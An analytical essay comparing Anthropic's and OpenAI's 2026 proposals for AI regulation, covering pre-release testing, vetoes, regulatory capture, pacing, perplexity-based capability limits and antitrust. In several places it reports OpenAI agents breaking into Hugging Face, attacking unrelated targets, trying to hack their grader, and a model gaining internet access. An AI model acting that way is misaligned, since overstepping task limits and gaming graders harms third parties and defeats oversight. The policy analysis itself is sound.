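OpenAI wants Congress to build up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, before giving it many duties. Once CAISI has the staff and equipment, developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release. CAISI would then recommend changes, but it could not approve or block releases.

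CAISI would also have a deadline, and if it missed it for lack of people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. This protects companies from waiting indefinitely, a common complaint about regulators. But it would also let Congress disable the check by cutting CAISI's budget, without voting against AI safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that most of what OpenAI's system needs to work does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it.

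Under OpenAI's plan, assessors certified by CAISI would periodically examine powerful models in companies' internal use, the security of model weights and progress toward AI that improves itself. Large developers would also undergo an annual audit. These checks matter because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while working for OpenAI, and a test before public release would have come too late to prevent this.

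*OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the company again asked for mandatory national rules, including independent assessment and "pre-deployment evaluation gates". Under the June blueprint, these gates could not block a release indefinitely, because a developer could release its model once the evaluation ended or the deadline passed.

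Five days later, Chris Lehane endorsed the FRONTIER Act's outside verifiers at a meeting with lawmakers in Washington. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI had never before supported a federal requirement for third-party assessment. Lehane had cautiously told the bill's sponsors that "we can support" the idea, according to Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026), and CBS News described the company as backing parts of the bill. His endorsement therefore does not commit OpenAI to supporting the emergency power to suspend models.

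The standard the verifiers would apply is in tension with what Altman told Politico three weeks later. Under the bill, a developer has done enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Altman said that catastrophic risk should never be part of the bargain. The two positions can partly be reconciled because the bill's threshold for a catastrophe, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, is far below the companies' own. But OpenAI has still endorsed a system that would weigh some catastrophes against benefits, which Altman says he rejects.

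| Instrument | Anthropic | OpenAI | Is it licensing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Supports | Supports | No |
| Independent audit | Supports | Supports, once a year | No |
| Outside testing before release | Supports, by an agency or licensed testers | Supports, by CAISI with a deadline | Only if the developer has to pass |
| Embedded evaluators | Supports, with access like an employee's | Supports the House bill's verifiers | No |
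| Power to block or reverse a release | Supports | Opposed in June 2026 | Yes, if silence means no |
| Power to block training or internal use | Supports since November 2026 | Not in its blueprint | Close to it in practice |

### Whether a test needs a veto behind it

OpenAI's approach is stronger than it may look. A developer that released a model after a damning public report would frighten its business customers and give evidence to anyone who later sued. OpenAI's blueprint also opposes blanket protection from liability, so the threat of lawsuits would remain. Regulators make mistakes too, and they have a reason to be too strict, because they will certainly hear about a disaster they allowed but may never hear from the people a wrongly blocked model would have helped.

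Lawsuits are a weak deterrent against the largest harms, though. A company can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of bankruptcy is no greater for a disaster costing trillions of dollars than for a much smaller one. A developer that is losing the race and running out of money has even less to fear. Amodei wants companies to stay liable for careless harm even when they have obeyed every regulation, but he does not think liability is enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer often critical of Anthropic, agreed with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), writing that liability is vital but "cannot do the job on its own".

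The FAA's record suggests that a veto needs a competent regulator too. The agency could have refused to certify Boeing's 737 MAX, but it delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and certified the aircraft in 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total, and the FAA grounded the fleet only after most other countries had done so. An AI regulator would depend on the companies at least as heavily, because they employ most of the people who understand the newest models.

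OpenAI is right that CAISI needs expertise before it needs power. But that is a reason to phase in a veto, and OpenAI's blueprint never includes one. Congress could combine the two plans by letting most models go ahead when the deadline passes, but requiring explicit approval for those that testers find dangerous in one of Amodei's four areas. Few models would then have to wait for approval, and an underfunded agency could not let a dangerous one through by missing the deadline.

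### Altman's license

In 2023 Altman asked for more regulation than Amodei does now. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 May, Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked him what rules he would write. Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the license. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He said he did not want to burden small companies or open-source developers, and he and his colleagues repeated this six days later in *Governance of superintelligence*.

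Two years later, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before a release. In June 2026 he again urged Congress to reject such approvals, but asked it to fund testing. OpenAI's blueprint that month called for mandatory tests of the most capable models, so Altman has returned to supporting compulsory rules, but not government approval.

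Amodei moved in the opposite direction, from supporting disclosure in 2025 to supporting a veto in 2026, and he can point to Mythos to explain the change. Altman's change is harder to explain by the evidence of danger, because he asked for licenses when GPT-4 was the best model and opposes them now that OpenAI has rated Astra "critical" for hacking.

Altman may have had respectable reasons for changing his mind. In 2023 a licensing agency was only an idea, and he may have concluded since then that Washington would run one badly. Chinese developers were also much further behind, so a delay seemed less risky. A less flattering explanation is that OpenAI was then clearly ahead and licenses would have slowed its rivals, whereas by 2025 it faced strong competitors and an administration that disliked regulation. Both explanations fit the dates, but anyone who attributes Anthropic's support for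 a regulator to self-interest has to consider the same motive for Altman's testimony.

### The charge against Anthropic

In 1971 the economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture, in which a company turns the rules against its competitors. He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it operates mostly for their benefit. American aviation is an extreme example. Until Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, a company needed permission from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly scheduled routes between states. From 1950 to 1974 the board received 79 applications from would-be airlines and approved none.

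Capture can also weaken regulation, because a regulator that grows close to an industry may stop enforcing its rules. Many critics saw the FAA's treatment of Boeing that way. Both kinds of capture happened in aviation, and Congress responded to them differently. It abolished the board that kept new airlines out, but tightened the FAA's supervision of Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes.

David Sacks, an investor who served as President Trump's adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of the first kind. In October 2025 he wrote that the company was using fear to carry out a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The dispute resumed in August 2026 on *All-In*, the podcast Sacks co-hosts. Gavin Baker, another investor, said people he trusted had told him Amodei predicted that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point".

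Anthropic's communications chief, Sasha de Marigny, called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Sacks correctly noted that Amodei himself had not addressed the claim directly, but a secondhand remark from unnamed people is poor evidence. Even a sincere belief that Anthropic will outgrow everyone would not show that its proposed laws are meant to make that happen.

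Amodei replied in a long post on X that Silicon Valley libertarians were too quick to see all regulation as capture, while people outside that circle saw it as a restraint on corporate power. He thought both views were too simple, because a regulation's effect depends on what it contains. He wrote that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies "while *advantaging* smaller competitors", for example by exempting companies with low revenue or low spending on training. He agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, but blamed the cost of computing. A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) listed regulatory capture, hype and "doomerism" among the accusations that Anthropic's support for regulation attracts.

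Sacks answered that a regulator would be "a DMV for AI". The Department of Motor Vehicles is the state office where Americans get driving licenses and register cars, and it is known for long queues. He expected a backlog of models awaiting approval while China, without such constraints, caught up. He also wrote that Amodei considers frontier AI "too powerful to distribute", while he and those who agree with him consider it "too powerful to centralize". Altman drew much the same contrast to Politico seven weeks later.

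Queues are a real problem, as the joke suggests, but OpenAI's deadline would largely solve it. The point about China is weaker than it sounds. Since August 2023, China has required developers to put public chatbots that could sway opinion through a security assessment and register them with the authorities. These rules are mainly for political control and offer little protection against a biological weapon, but Chinese companies have gone through such official checks for years and stayed competitive.

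Kahn defended regulation with a comparison to restaurants. He wrote that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, despite food safety rules that in some ways exceed the federal rules on OpenAI. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because restaurants are cheap to open and have many rivals, so a few closures hardly matter. Frontier AI has only a handful of serious competitors, and losing even one would change the market. He was more convincing when he argued that regulation is not the main reason the car industry is concentrated.

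### Who would pay

Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to ask who would bear the costs. Plans, audits and evaluators cost roughly the same for any company required to have them, so a big company can absorb these fixed costs more easily. A company with more to sell, however, loses more money from delays.

Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion by August. An imaginary competitor with revenue of $600 million a year would be just large enough for Anthropic's proposed rules to cover it. In this hypothetical comparison, compliance costs each company $20 million a year, a new model would raise each company's sales by 10%, and testing delays the model's release by four weeks.

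| | Anthropic | Competitor just above the line | Startup below the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | $20 million | $20 million | Nothing |
| Sales lost to the delay | $500 million | About $5 million | Nothing |
| Total as a share of annual revenue | 0.8% | About 4% | Nothing |

On these figures, Anthropic pays about twenty times as much as its competitor in dollars, but the competitor pays about five times as much relative to its size. The startup pays nothing and gains four weeks on both. Amodei is right about the smallest companies, and Sacks has a point about those just large enough to be a threat. A company that has raised billions but barely begun selling would be in the worst position, because its research spending would bring it under the rules before it had the revenue to pay for lawyers and auditors.

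The cost of compliance, including audits, would still keep out far fewer competitors than the cost of chips and researchers. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research, another threshold for Anthropic's proposed rules, would spend a fiftieth of that amount on compliance if it cost the hypothetical $20 million.

Open-weight developers have the best reason to complain about a veto, which would block their models much more often than Anthropic's because users can remove an open model's safeguards. If the government blocked the strongest free models, Anthropic would lose some of its cheapest competition. It would benefit even if Amodei never wanted that and the blocked models were dangerous.

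Other parts of Amodei's proposals do not look like an attempt at regulatory capture. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argued that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect companies from liability. Incumbents usually want federal law to block stricter state rules and to protect companies that comply from lawsuits. Anthropic was also asking for a stronger regulator in June. The administration that would appoint that regulator had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk a few months earlier, and a company planning to control its regulator would normally wait for a friendlier administration.

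The more likely danger is that an agency will be captured after it is set up. Few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked for the companies that build one. When the US government set up CAISI's predecessor, it hired Paul Christiano, who had run a safety team at OpenAI, to lead its work on AI safety. He was an excellent choice, but an agency that wants the best people will keep recruiting from the laboratories, and some of its staff will expect to go back. The House bill addresses part of this problem by requiring verifiers to disclose their funding and show that they are independent of the industry. It also lets officials raise the size thresholds but not lower them, which would stop a captured agency from extending the requirements to startups.

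### The same test for OpenAI

OpenAI's proposals would impose lower costs on everyone, including OpenAI. Mandatory evaluation would apply only to the most capable models, so OpenAI would be among the few companies to face it. The House bill's verifiers would examine only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Newcomers would face neither requirement. By this measure, OpenAI has a stronger claim than Anthropic that it is sparing smaller competitors.

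However, OpenAI also wants federal agencies to stop using frontier AI that has not had a recognized safety evaluation, and to stop buying products that rely on it for sensitive work. The safety argument is sound, but OpenAI already works with CAISI. If evaluations were slow, companies further back in the queue would be shut out of government contracts. The deadline would not help them, because it would only let them release a model to the public, and agencies would still require the evaluation.

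A single federal law that overrode state rules on frontier safety would also benefit OpenAI, along with every other developer that sells nationally. Startups would perhaps gain most, since they can least afford the legal work of complying with fifty sets of rules. The benefit is suspicious only if the federal rules are weaker than those they replace. OpenAI would keep the duties that California, New York and Illinois have in common and add CAISI's evaluation, so the federal rules would initially be stricter on paper. But states could no longer respond if Congress failed to keep up.

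The charge of capture that fits OpenAI best is the second kind, in which the industry gets rules that are too weak. Under its blueprint, OpenAI would submit to tests, publish the results and still decide for itself whether to release the model. This would not keep competitors out, so Sacks has little reason to object to it. But the company that stands to profit would make the most important decision, and a regulator that can only make recommendations would find it hard to show that ignoring them had harmed the public until after something had gone wrong.

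Unlike Sacks, Altman did not accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture in the remarks that journalists quoted from the October interview. The accusation would have been awkward coming from him. In 2023, after he asked the Senate for licensing of AI, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that some AI executives calling for regulation stood to profit from a cartel of government-approved suppliers.

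## Slowing the development of frontier models

On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman agreed with him the same day. Three weeks later, Altman told Politico how far apart their companies were. The two statements are consistent. Pacing, or deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models so that safety work can keep up, affects how soon a stronger model will exist. Altman's October complaint was about who may use a model once it exists and whether its developer needs permission to release it.

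Altman's argument about resilience gives him a reason to want a slowdown. In July, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, he said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to leave "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The two positions conflict over enforcement. A company can slow its own development, but it needs an agreement or a law to slow its competitors, and a law that can halt a training run is hard to describe as light-touch regulation.

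### Amodei's argument

The best-known earlier call for a pause was an open letter of March 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could barely act in the world or deceive anyone, so testing them for dangerous motives was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models now show the failures that researchers want to understand. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reached critical capability levels, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

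Two developments that summer persuaded Amodei to ask for that time. AI had begun to advance much faster, mainly because models were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Then, in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

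He gave that date to express a worry and did not calculate it, so it deserves little weight. But his case depends only on the weaker claim that capabilities are improving faster than the means of controlling them. OpenAI's failure to explain some of its own agents' behavior supports that claim.

His plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators lasting access, so that outsiders can check whether it keeps its promises.
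2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

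### What Altman endorsed

Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). He also called the evaluators a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks.

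That last remark is credible, and Altman was not simply following Amodei. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026) wrote in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a staff meeting Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rival laboratories.

Altman therefore matched the first step at once, and within days he supported the aims of the other two. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that he called for common standards among AI companies and for cooperation between the United States and China on safety rules. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he accepted that a greater focus on safety would have drawbacks. According to Constantin's *Sam Altman* (2026), he wrote three days after Amodei's essay that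 OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, and he too insisted that pacing did not mean stopping.

His endorsement did not extend to a government veto. After the essay, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's public policy chief, called for a national testing law "with the power to block the most advanced models that prove to be unsafe", Berkowitz reported. She also wanted to keep the most advanced chips from China. Altman had urged Congress in June to reject mandatory approvals, and he did not retract that position in what journalists quoted from his writing in support of Amodei that September weekend.

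### A speed limit on AI that builds AI

The last two of the five principles in Part 2 would put pacing into law. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei pointed out that AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as filtering data, and that nobody needs to forbid this. At the other extreme, a model might build its successor without human intervention or understanding, and that successor might do the same. He thought it would be dangerous for any company to try this soon.

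He suggested a waiting period to distinguish between the two. Under the proposal, quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

The rule would have little effect while a new model takes many months to build, but a large effect if AI could build the next model in a week. If each model were used to improve the next, a 60-day wait would allow at most six new models a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Much depends on what counts as "significantly" more capable, because a company could try to improve its models in steps too small to trigger the wait.

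Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors a pause. In his group's model, the rule starts in January 2027, applies to every small improvement, and delays the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stresses that these are medians of very wide ranges. Even so, two months is far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped to gain.

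The other principle, which Amodei calls "pacing the frontier", would do more to slow development. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), the law would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or deploy a model beyond them without matching improvements in safety and security. The restriction has no fixed duration, so if safety research stalled, frontier development would stall too.

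Lifland objects that officials would have to judge whether a company's safeguards were good enough, and that the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle such disputes. His group would cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Regulators can count chips more easily than they can judge a safety argument, but a cap slows careful and careless companies equally and gives neither a reason to improve its safeguards.

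### OpenAI's ceiling

Altman and Greg Brockman published their own proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Part 2. They wanted to keep building smarter AI, and they praised competition for giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. But they also wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. They argued that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

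They proposed two principles. The first is that companies should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each successive capability threshold, which is almost the same as Amodei's fifth principle. The second is that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", a ceiling with no close equivalent among Amodei's five. In principle the ceiling is stricter than a speed limit, because it can prevent a company from reaching a given level of capability rather than only affecting when it does.

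The word "evolving" weakens the proposed limits. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Altman explained on X that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and "as human capabilities grow". Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the essay's title, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. He is right if the companies themselves decide when to raise the limits. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and Brockman named no government body or outside verifier to make that decision.

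### Perplexity as a measure of progress

A ceiling requires a scale for comparing models, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. He proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text. Altman called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a long time, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

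To measure perplexity, researchers give the model text that it did not see in training. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The researchers take the probability *p* of the token that actually came next, calculate −ln *p*, and average the results over the whole text. This average is the loss, or log-perplexity, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose the model gave the correct tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1. The loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0) / 3 = 0.69, and the perplexity is 2, which is equivalent to an average uncertainty between two equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

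OpenAI uses some of its own unpublished code as the test text. The losses in the table come from Faisal's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (2026) and 新智元's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026). The other columns can be calculated from the losses if OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
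| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | 0.73 | 2.08 | 48% |

The differences look small, but at a loss of about 0.76 OpenAI's models began solving open problems in mathematics. The loss fell further in 2026 than in the previous three years or more. OpenAI's chart shows only a question mark for the range from 0.68 to 0.70, and Pachocki said he did not know what abilities would appear there. Under his proposal, companies would not cross a first limit until their methods for monitoring AI had reached a definite milestone.

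Perplexity avoids one weakness of the compute thresholds in existing laws, because a model that reaches the same ability with less computation will still have a low loss. A researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made this point in a comment quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December, The Rupture Brief reported. He published Anthropic's loss figures but noted that they can't be compared with other companies' figures because each company tests on its own code. Some code is more predictable, and companies also divide text into tokens differently.

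His more important objection was that companies could obey a limit on pretraining and put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model is rewarded for high-scoring answers. He compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which have almost the same loss (about 0.904) but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Kaplan warned that relying more on reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path", which is plausible because a model trained to get high scores can learn to cheat, as the agents that attacked their grader did.

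Pachocki had acknowledged both limitations, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026). The first can be fixed. A neutral body could write a secret test text, and evaluators embedded in each company could run it and report the loss per character, so that the choice of tokens no longer mattered. The second is harder to fix, and probably means that perplexity can be one warning sign among several but not the only limit.

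### What the companies have slowed so far

Both companies have acted before any law required it. In August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, Dupré (2026) wrote that the company was slowing the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns. OpenAI also said it would slow work on Astra, then released the model at the start of September. Later that month, a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

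| Company | What it slowed | For how long | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, disclosed on 18 August | Security after the Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Security and safety work |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of model weights, and alignment |
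| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | A trial of the proposed speed limit |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Risk of misuse |

OpenAI acted after accidents, while Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay. This difference favors Anthropic, but less than it seems to, because OpenAI's accidents helped persuade Amodei to slow down. OpenAI's September pause was shorter but went further, stopping all training on its strongest models. Anthropic postponed one stage of one model and continued other research.

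Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay fully automated AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it, but Amodei calls these steps experiments, so Anthropic has not promised to do so. OpenAI's 11-day pause is likewise unlikely to have delayed anything by much more than 11 days. The main benefit of these pauses is the work the companies did during them. Parekh reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, in addition to dozens who had already moved, and that the company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems.

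OpenAI used its time to change its rules, which *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes. Frontier models now train without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-backed arguments that a model is safe enough. It must now review a model before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before release. The ban on internet access is the reform most relevant to the Hugging Face break-in, because those agents were still being tested when they got out. The weakness of the reviews is that OpenAI judges its own safety cases.

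### Altman's remark about Anthropic's safety

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, Altman and Brockman appeared at The New York Times' DealBook Summit. When asked about Anthropic's safety practices, Altman replied, "I don't know," according to Katz, and added that he thought Anthropic didn't really know what OpenAI was doing either. He said that a race "in the fog of war" was bad and that the time called for more caution.

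Altman said that he didn't know whether Anthropic was safe, and that Anthropic didn't know whether OpenAI was either. The headline version leaves out the second part and sounds like an accusation against a competitor on the eve of its stock market debut. The full answer is much milder and matches what he and Brockman wrote 12 days later, when they complained of having to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept to the same standards. They said the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Still, Altman could have declined to answer, and he must have known how his opening words would look in print.

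Anthropic does not appear to have replied to Altman directly. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to say little in public. Kaplan's decision in December to publish Anthropic's loss figures was a more useful response than a denial would have been, because OpenAI learned something from it about what Anthropic was doing.

### Whether companies should set the pace

Dave Karpf accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that every step of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, which could revise the plan whenever it became inconvenient. He wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". Outside monitoring works in banking because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, but monitors who depend on a company's goodwill end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting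 firm that failed to stop the fraud at Enron.

Amodei can reply that he asked governments in that same essay to make the first step compulsory, and that Part 2 is a plan for legislation. Karpf's criticism now fits OpenAI's proposal better, since Altman and Brockman propose that companies agree on a ceiling among themselves. But it still partly applies to Anthropic because, until Congress acts, the company decides how long its 14-day experiment lasts and whether its misuse filters are good enough to resume releases.

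The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made the harsher charge that Amodei's plan would concentrate enormous power in Anthropic. As a criticism of pacing, that is doubtful, because a company at the frontier has to slow down first, which gives those behind it time to catch up.

### Competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. When companies agree to hold back better products, customers lose the benefits of competition, and good intentions may not be a defense. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

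Amodei therefore asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without breaking the law. Governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

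The subscribers will need more than a few approving posts to prove an agreement, because American courts do not treat similar behavior as proof of one. Each company is free to slow down on its own, so Altman is right that OpenAI needed no waiver to pause training or admit evaluators. His case is weaker on the ceiling, because an agreement among rivals to stop at a certain level of capability is the kind of arrangement the statute covers. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, published an argument that a coordinated pause presents the legal problem "in its sharpest form" and that uncertainty about the law already discourages companies from working together on safety.

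A waiver is also risky because companies allowed to discuss safety in private might also discuss prices. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the US Chamber of Commerce's questions for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. European law leaves even less room for an exemption. Constantin notes that the European Union abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and that its only soft protection for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

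Legislation would largely avoid the antitrust problem. If Congress limits the pace of development, the companies don't have to agree on a limit among themselves, and American law lets competitors lobby together for a statute. This is a practical advantage of Amodei's approach over OpenAI's, whether or not anyone trusts the companies.

### Whether rivals would follow

Each company might prefer that everyone slow down, yet still gain by racing ahead while the others wait. Lawfare quotes one market leader as saying it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". That promise requires nothing of the company until someone can verify a slowdown, which is why Amodei made evaluators his first step. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman took his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicts that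 getting every frontier developer to agree will be difficult.

China is a harder case than any American competitor. According to Parekh, Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, but Amodei would like an extra year or two for alignment. The United States can't slow down for that long and stay ahead unless China slows down too, either by agreement or because export controls deprive it of chips. Amodei wants to pursue both, but China has little reason to trust a country that is trying to cut off its chip supply.

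Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the same short lead. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, so the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei in effect replies that a pause might give the lead to an authoritarian state before any deal existed. So far the two governments have taken smaller steps. The White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't limit what either country may train.

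## What each company has supported in law and politics

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, so the fights over state bills since 2024 are the best evidence of how each company behaves when a rule might soon apply to it. An endorsement is the strongest evidence of support while a bill can still fail, because a company gives up little by praising a bill that a governor has already signed.

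### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol and test each model well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that it would not cause a catastrophe. They would also have needed a way to switch off any model they controlled directly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed adding outside audits from 2028, with the state's attorney general enforcing the whole bill.

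Anthropic would not back this version. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) objected that the state could sue a developer for large penalties before any harm had occurred. It also doubted that officials could write good detailed rules for everyone, because it had spent months drafting its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when it applied the policy to a product launch. It proposed that developers publish their own plans and be honest about them. If a weak plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic also wanted to scrap a planned state agency and give developers 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident.

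Legislators accepted many of these changes, though not the longer deadline. On 21 August, while the bill could still fail, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support. In a second letter signed by Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added "we are not certain of this". Anthropic thought the bill invited overreach because the attorney general could still ask a court to restrain a developer before any harm occurred.

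OpenAI opposed the bill on the same day. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that biological and nuclear dangers were national security matters that federal agencies were best equipped to handle, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. It had, however, endorsed a bill in Congress to strengthen the federal AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor. In his reply, reported in PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Wiener doubted that Congress would act and pointed out that leaving California would not help a company, because the bill covered anyone doing business in the state.

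Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mostly for other reasons. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he wrote that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He added that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, contrary to OpenAI's main argument.

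Wiener and Amodei were right about Congress, which has still not acted more than two years later. But Anthropic's letters are awkward for the company today, because it helped remove from SB 1047 the kind of power it now wants the federal government to have. Amodei had allowed for such a change, writing in August 2024 that prescriptive rules like those for aerospace might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". He proposed his aviation-style regulator 22 months later.

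### SB 53

Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, which was much closer to what Anthropic had asked for the previous July. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect in January 2026. The main duties fall on developers above the law's thresholds for computing and revenue, who must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it;
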